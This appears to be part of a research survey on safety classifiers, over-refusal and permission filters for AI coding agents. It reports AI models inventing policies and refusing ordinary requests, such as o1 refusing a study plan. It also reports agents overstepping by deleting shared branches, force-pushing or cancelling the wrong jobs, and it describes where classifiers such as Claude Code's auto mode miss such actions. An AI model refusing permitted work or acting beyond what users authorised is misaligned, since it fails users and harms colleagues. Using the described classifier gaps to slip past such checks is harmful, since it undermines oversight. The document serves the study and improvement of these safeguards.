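| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
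|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Images with text: harmless requests answered | 48% | 96% |
| Images with text: safe answers | 99% | 96% |

o1 handled difficult harmful requests much better than GPT-4o, but it answered only about four more of the 250 harmless questions on XSTest. Over-refusal fell most on requests that combined text and images, but unsafe answers there also rose from 1% to 4%. The two models also differ in much more than their safety training. o1 could reason before answering, while GPT-4o had to answer at once, and OpenAI names the lack of time to reason as another cause of refusal errors.

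A model can also recall its rules incorrectly. OpenAI checked about 100,000 responses from an early version of o1 and found 91 in which the model invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after concluding that this would be "doping".

Smaller models seem to do better with short rules and worked examples. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models either a long list of safety rules or brief principles with illustrative cases. The long list made all three less helpful on XSTest. The researchers suspect that it drew attention to words such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs. With the long list, Deepthought-8B's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests fell from 6.2% to 1.6%, but the smaller Llama 3's rose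 from 0.6% to 2.6%. With short principles and cases, both models complied with 0.3% of these requests.

The comparison changes two things, since the prompt with cases also has far fewer rules. Testing the long list with the same cases added would show which change mattered. Jin and colleagues later trained models by reinforcement learning on reasoning that used the short version, and the share of XSTest questions answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for Llama 3 and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought. Each gain is only a few questions, but harmful compliance also fell.

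### Rules that generate the examples

Anthropic's researchers used written rules to make training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of forbidden and allowed categories. In the version for chemical weapons, buying and purifying restricted chemicals are forbidden, while school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals are allowed. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased them for variety, added ordinary harmless conversations, and trained classifiers on the result. (Anthropic took a similar route when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules.)

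The classifier still learns from verdict labels, but the developers no longer depend on the examples they already have. If the classifier blocks too many questions about cleaning products, they can add that category to the allowed list and generate thousands of examples.

The first version, which covered several kinds of weapon, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The team then wrote a much more complete list of harmless categories, generated more data and reset the thresholds. With these methods, the false positive rate for the original subjects was about 1.7%. A narrower classifier for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

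Sharma and colleagues found that their classifier became much worse at catching harmful content when they left out the training examples produced from the list of allowed categories, even though the data still contained a general pool of harmless conversations. Including those examples improved detection by over 40%. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry low scores can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. Some supposedly harmless prompts from automated testing were too close to the forbidden categories to be useful, and the team left them out because they made the labels noisier.

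False positives remained common near the line. The chemical weapons classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in the graduate-level GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors, so part of the difficulty was probably understanding the chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a larger model by prompting it with instructions instead of training it on the generated data. It caught less and added more refusals, even with 32 examples in its prompt. But its basic instructions contained only two short criteria and some general cautions, so we don't know how it would have done with the full constitution.

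*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor trained on the same kind of data flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. Its design probably explains much of this result. The system evaluates each answer together with the question, and a low-compute first check selects which exchanges get closer examination.

### Where the wording runs out

Suppose a policy forbids "operational detail" about break-ins. A complete set of steps clearly counts and a history of burglary clearly doesn't, but naming the type of tool a burglar would need could go either way. A model that reads this rule still has to guess where the line falls among such requests, much as the classifier in the running example had to guess where it fell between 20 and 80.

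*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much readers disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. To find revealing cases, the method gives a language model two versions of a policy and asks for short scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. A safety team could use such scenarios to see which cases a vague term leaves undecided before any model has to apply it.

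Some conventions are impossible to guess from a general rule. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of the question "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" A model with only the general categories classified it as harmless. Under the platform's working rules, rhetorical questions that challenge a prohibition counted as a risk, and the model could follow that convention only once it had the relevant guidance.

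More detailed rules help on average. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), replacing brief descriptions with fuller policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. The gains were largest for more subjective topics such as harassment and self-harm.

### Same rule, different words

If a model understood a policy perfectly, a faithful paraphrase of it would not change any of the model's verdicts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested this on small models from 2024. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless questions the models flagged.

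| Model | Original instruction | Paraphrased instruction | Original, with answer letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 49% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34% | 35% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 24% | 16% |

Rewording the policy halved Llama's false positives but barely affected the other two models. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" had a larger effect on all three, though both effects were small for Qwen. The letters have nothing to do with the policy, so much of this instability comes from the models rather than from vague rules.

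Policy writers can use this instability to find unclear wording. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then labelled the same posts under both versions. People reviewed only the posts whose verdicts differed and clarified the wording responsible. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar check in a live system, which marks cases with inconsistent verdicts as borderline and sends them back to the policy writers.

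Two wordings are too few to catch most borderline cases. If a model forbids a case with probability $q$ under each of $m$ wordings, independently, its verdicts all agree with probability

$$q^m + (1-q)^m$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the verdicts from two wordings match half the time, but the verdicts from five all match only 6% of the time. In a clear case with $q$ at 0.99, all five still match 95% of the time. The check can't detect an error that the model makes under every wording.

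Chakrabarti and colleagues used their clarified policies to train CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model. For each subject, they wrote stricter and looser versions of the policy, so the same post could be forbidden under one and allowed under another. A model can't fit these labels by applying a single general idea of harm, so it has to use the policy's text. On policies held out from training, CoPE's F1 was 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o. Each policy also included borderline examples, but they didn't measure how much those helped.

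They also avoided rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. That made the policies easier to apply consistently, but many safety policies depend on those facts.

### Models that ignore the text

A model may also read a clear rule but still judge by its own idea of harm. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that broke a supplied policy and deleting only the rules it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model built to apply custom policies, did so in 36%. The 64% is weak evidence of careful reading, because Qwen3-4B's F1 was 26.9 out of 100 with the full policy.

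Earlier safety training may cause some of this. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers by starting from a model without safety training, perhaps because a safety-trained model tends to treat any talk of explosives as harmful. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests the problem directly by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict changes.

### Rules against examples on Bluesky

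The most direct comparison of rules and examples is in Majumdar, Paul and colleagues' *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave recent models either written policy or past moderation decisions.

With only short descriptions of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules on what counts and what is exempt roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The other approach showed the models ten past violations for each label and ten safe posts. The table shows F1 for random posts and for unmoderated posts that closely resembled moderated ones.

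| Model | Random posts: rules, examples | Similar to moderated posts: rules, examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.79, 0.76 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so small differences in the first column mean little. The second column is more reliable, and neither approach consistently leads there either. But Gemma took about 6.5 times as long to process posts with examples as with rules, and Gemini cost 2.7 times as much. Several weaker models also did worse with examples than with rules.

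Typical violations of each rule worked best as examples. Choosing past violations similar to the post under review made the models flag too much. These similar posts were all forbidden, and the safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by established organisations, so a model reviewing a harmless joke would see ten forbidden jokes and no allowed ones. Contrast pairs would have added similar posts that were allowed. The result is therefore a reason to avoid one-sided examples, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that examples near the line help.

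A policy with 177 rules did not settle every case. Gemma and Qwen, two models given the full policy, sometimes reached different verdicts by relying on different parts of it. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and preferred the same decision in only 40% of them.

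### When to use each

A written rule is the better starting point when the policy changes often, when customers want the line in different places, or when there are few labels. It works best if the deciding fact is visible in the content, such as whether an answer gives quantities. Training on examples makes more sense when the policy is stable, the traffic is heavy and the developers have many consistent labels. Training can also help even when a model could read the rule in its prompt. In the FlexBench test, FlexGuard, which was trained on scores based on a rubric, did better than GPT-5 with the rubric in its prompt.

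Most safety teams would probably do best with both a written rule and examples. They could write down the rule and its exceptions, add allowed and forbidden cases from close to the line, and use the same text to generate training data if reading it every time takes too much compute. *Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and decides each new case by a vote over the labels of similar past cases, so developers change the policy by relabelling those past cases. This avoids sensitivity to the rule's wording, but a new kind of case may have no close precedent.

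Someone also has to decide the cases that neither the rule nor the examples settle. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on deliberation, appeals and an understanding of the community, and that putting a policy in a prompt does not replace them. If an appeal shows that the model misread a clear rule, the developers need to fix the model. If it shows that reasonable people read the rule differently, the developers need to choose a reading and add the case to the policy.

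## How do filters for AI agents tell permitted actions from forbidden ones?

A filter can apply a rule against deleting other people's work only if it has information about who owns the work. Suppose an AI agent asks to run a command that deletes a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository. The filter should allow the command if the user owns the branch and asked the agent to delete it, but should block the same command if the branch belongs to a colleague who still needs it.

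The correct label depends on both the action and the authorisation behind it. A filter that receives only the action has to give identical commands the same label. If 90% of branch deletions are authorised, such a filter is most accurate when it allows them all, but it then misses every forbidden deletion.

As with content, the severity of an agent's action is a poor guide to how far it is from the safety boundary. Wiping a company's live customer database is among the most severe actions possible on a computer, yet one sentence from the right person can make it permissible.

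Users rarely state all their limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks such as tidying a folder, where one of the old files might be the only copy of a live system's passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the matched scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. These runs had no filter, so the figures describe the agent's behavior, but a filter would have had to infer the same unstated limits.

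Some filters look for signs that outside content, such as a web page, has shaped an action, because attackers plant instructions there. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows why this is a poor way to tell whether an action is permitted. Its experiments moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, much as a user might ask an agent to pay an invoice without repeating the amount. The action was still authorised, but its score looked more like an attack's in all 24 matched cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than making the action unauthorised did.

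### What auto mode's classifier sees

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, lets routine steps such as reading a file run unchecked. A classifier allows or blocks riskier steps based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and other actions it proposes).

Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from this record because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, such as by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This leaves the classifier without some of the facts it needs. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs and picks the one with the closest name. The classifier receives the request and the cancellation but not the list, so it may be unable to tell whose job the agent picked.

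When Anthropic also gave the classifier Claude's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on the company's test of overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and contained the agent's own account of events. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because most of the evidence of permission is in the user's messages.

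The classifier checks each action against more than twenty written rules on what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user intended. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorise a repair. In one incident behind these rules, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

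As the earlier table showed, the classifier's two stages, a quick check and a slower review, together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 overeager ones. The second stage can only release what the first has caught, so the overall miss rate is

$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,r$$

where $m_1$ is the first stage's miss rate and $r$ is the share of caught dangerous actions that the second stage releases. With $m_1$ at 6.6% and $m$ at 17%, $r$ is about 11%. The second stage therefore cleared about 95% of the false alarms, at the price of releasing roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had stopped.

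A false alarm usually does little harm, because Claude receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared systems, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent took this as a reason to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

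Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix that didn't cost more than it gained. This is what one would expect if the mistake is about consent. Telling the classifier to be more suspicious of force-pushes would also block the ones that users had requested. (The finding rests on few cases. If Anthropic examined only the nine misses among the 52 actions, "most" could mean five.)

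The classifier did better when it was usually clear whether the user had consented. Its two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders. Few users would want their passwords sent to a stranger's server, so the classifier can usually classify such an action correctly without determining what a vague request permits.

### A test made of ambiguous requests

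*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests whose scope was deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs and restarting faulty services. The prompts vary in how specific the instruction is, how many items it could cover and how important the affected system is.

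A fixed rule determines what each prompt authorises. If the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The two names differ by one letter, and the cancellation command doesn't show which job the user meant.

Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these 142 through (81%), some of them because it doesn't send every kind of action to its classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%).

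Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%. Gaps in coverage account for the difference between 81% and 70%, and the remaining difference is much too large to be chance. The choice of cases probably explains most of it. Suppose the classifier misses 70% of the unauthorised actions that closely resemble permitted ones and 5% of all others. If 18% of a collection were of the difficult kind, its miss rate would be

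$$0.18 \times 0.70 + 0.82 \times 0.05 \approx 17\%$$

On difficult cases alone, it would be 70%. The 5% and 18% are invented to illustrate that the same classifier could produce both results.

The way Anthropic collected its 52 actions makes this more plausible. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the collection omits any overeager action that nobody noticed. People are more likely to overlook the cancellation of a similarly named job than the loss of a database. The 17% may therefore understate how often the classifier misses overeager actions in ordinary use. AmPermBench almost certainly overstates that rate.

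The false positives also suggest that the cases in AmPermBench were harder. Both error rates were far higher there than in Anthropic's tests, as one would expect if the classifier couldn't tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. A classifier that was only more lenient would have missed more unauthorised actions but blocked fewer authorised ones. When the prompts involved important systems instead of minor ones, auto mode's overall miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier seems to have been stricter about important systems without being much better at recognising permission.

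The benchmark has weaknesses. The tasks were artificial, Claude attempted each prompt only once, and a language model judged the actions, agreeing with a human checker on 44 of 50. One of the four kinds of work, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would have been 64%. Auto mode didn't change the final outcomes much, since Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 without any permission checks.

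After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more of the missing facts. The classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, since the same upload can be routine in one case and a leak in another. If a command could discard unsaved changes, the classifier is first shown what those changes are. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

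These were hostile actions rather than vague requests, so the figures don't show how the new version would do on AmPermBench, but they suggest that supplying the deciding fact can help where more cautious instructions can't. According to OpenAI, its reviewer for Codex also considers an action's context, weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

### Is the filter better than a person?

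In Anthropic's August 2026 study, described earlier, paid testers blocked 143 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 937. Readers can also use the published figures to compare the two command by command.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the filter's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

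The testers may have been less careful than people are with their own work, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, so the testers' habits don't look unusual. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, however. People evidently use judgement when the question is worth their time, and it may be better to settle what the agent is allowed to do when they review a plan than when they approve a single command.

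Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study. A filter that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. The study also didn't include commands like those in AmPermBench, which look ordinary and are forbidden only because of who owns the target.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, but people choose their own mode, and those who approve each step by hand may be doing different work. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security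 results.

### One operation, four contexts

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that isolates permission by using contrast sets that vary the evidence instead of the action. It has 50 operations, each in four contexts, two that authorise it and two that don't. One operation is a $75 refund to a customer, which an employee with authority to make refunds of up to $100 may issue unless someone has withdrawn that authority.

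Three people with security experience independently labelled all 200 contexts. All three agreed on 186, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. This is much higher than the agreement on borderline content in earlier sections, which suggests that questions of permission can have clear answers when all the evidence is available. However, the annotators saw the four contexts of each operation side by side, which makes the deciding detail easier to spot.

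Jing and colleagues tested eight systems on 40 of the operations, covering 160 contexts in total. A filter that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half of the contexts right.

| System | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Authorised operations allowed (of 80) | Unusable outputs (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
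| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two systems made no mistakes, but Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations because it checks for harmful content, and a refund request contains none. The researchers included it to test whether content labels would carry over to questions of permission, and the labels hardly did.

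The perfect scores don't mean that the problem is solved, because each context states the policy, the request and the evidence in a short text. A filter for a coding agent has to find the user's consent in a long conversation and may never see who owns a file. Small changes in the setup also led to errors. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned at length before its perfect answers, but with reasoning switched off and a fixed output format, it wrongly denied five or six authorised operations in each of three runs.

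A second part of the benchmark uses 1,215 requests from public examples for access-control software, with the software's own decisions as labels. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% of these right, but gpt-oss-safeguard got only 84.2% and denied 174 of 767 authorised requests. One denied request came from an employee who wanted to see an expense claim she had submitted. The policy let submitters edit claims and editors view them, so recognising her permission required combining two rules, which the model failed to do.

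The weaker systems judged some operations correctly in one context and wrongly in another. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.5-9B gave a plain verdict on each context and got 84% right, but it got all four contexts right for only 22 of the 40 operations.

### Blocks that aren't decisions

When the model's output makes no sense, the safe choice for an action filter is to block the action. Jing and colleagues' systems did this, so a block caused by a malfunction could look like a correct decision.

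PolicyGuard seems to have stopped 33 of the 80 forbidden operations. But the operations it allowed and its unusable outputs add up to all 160 contexts, so it never gave a readable denial. Every forbidden operation it stopped was the result of an unusable output, and so was every authorised one. (The researchers had adapted PolicyGuard from a somewhat different task and limited its answers to four tokens, so this says little about how it performs in its intended role.)

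Qwen3.5-9B had the same problem when the researchers asked it to list its findings and evidence along with its verdict. None of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because the software couldn't read the model's output. Only ten of the 80 authorised operations went ahead. The researchers then forced the output into a valid format without changing the instructions. Every verdict became readable, 71 authorised operations went ahead, and still no forbidden one did.

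The two versions would look equally good if we measured only the miss rate. Counting authorised operations shows that something is wrong with the first version, and counting unusable outputs shows what to repair.

Adding a second reviewer can also make a filter look safer while making it less useful. On the access-control requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring approval from gpt-oss-safeguard as well removed that error but blocked 171 more authorised requests. If the harm from each type of error is proportional to the number of errors, the second reviewer is worth adding only when a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong denial. In this test, 37% of requests were forbidden. If only 1% were, the ratio would be about 9,900. Both ratios are very uncertain because they depend on a single wrong approval.

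### Learning from safe behaviour alone

All these tests need examples of forbidden actions, which are hard to collect. Anthropic had only 52 from real sessions. Records of ordinary work are plentiful, though, and robotics researchers have studied how much a machine can learn about limits from acceptable behaviour alone.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator takes the cheapest route that breaks no rules, and that the robot knows how to calculate the cost. Let $\xi^*$ be the route it observed and $c$ the cost. Every route $\xi$ that was physically possible and had

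$$c(\xi) < c(\xi^*)$$

must then have broken a rule, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The robot thus gets forbidden examples without anyone having to show it one.

Suppose a floor has square tiles one metre wide, and someone wants to reach the tile two places to the right. The direct route is 2 metres long, but the person walks diagonally around the middle tile, a distance of 2.83 metres. Since the direct route was shorter and its first and last tiles are clearly allowed, the middle tile must be forbidden. If there had been two tiles in between, the detour would have shown only that at least one of them was forbidden.

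In an example from Chou and colleagues, a grid of 25 squares contains a U-shaped forbidden area. Treating four safe routes only as lists of allowed squares left 256 possible forbidden areas. Considering the more efficient routes that the demonstrator had avoided reduced these to three, which no further demonstration could have distinguished.

The method can detect a limit only where the limit makes the most efficient route longer. A demonstrator who walks in a straight line past a forbidden tile shows nothing about it, because there was no shorter route to reject. Chou and colleagues also proved that the robot can be certain only about an outer layer of the forbidden area, no thicker than the longest single step. Any shortcut through the middle has to cross the edge first, so the demonstrator would have avoided it even if only the edge were forbidden.

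The demonstrator must also be efficient. If people sometimes take routes up to 50% longer than necessary, the robot can use a 2.83-metre detour to rule out only routes shorter than $2.83 / 1.5$, or 1.89 metres. The detour would therefore not show that the direct route of 2 metres was forbidden.

Robey, Hu and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) by treating unfamiliar states as forbidden. They train a function to be positive at the states the demonstrators visited and negative in a thin layer around those states. They also require that the robot always has some move that keeps it inside the positive region. Given a good model of how the robot moves and dense enough examples, they can prove that it will stay safe.

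The learned boundary then follows the demonstrations instead of the real limit. In one of their tests, anywhere with both coordinates at or below 1 was safe. The demonstrations circled the origin, and the learned safe region was a ring between about 0.23 and 0.40 from the centre, which excluded most of the safe area, including the middle of the ring. Robey and colleagues describe a way to readmit enclosed areas like this, but the method still can't tell unfamiliar areas from forbidden ones. Such caution can also leave a robot unable to work. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) found that the area a robot can guarantee to be safe may be tiny or in separate pieces, so its method allows routes through doubtful areas while keeping the expected violations low.

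The reasoning behind the robotics experiments partly applies to software agents too. If a developer deletes ten branches one by one when a single command would have been quicker, the quicker command might have removed something that had to stay. The developer may also simply prefer to work that way, which is hard to rule out because the effort of typing can't be measured as reliably as the length of a route. If a user's work never involves the live customer database, even years of safe sessions won't show whether the agent may change it.
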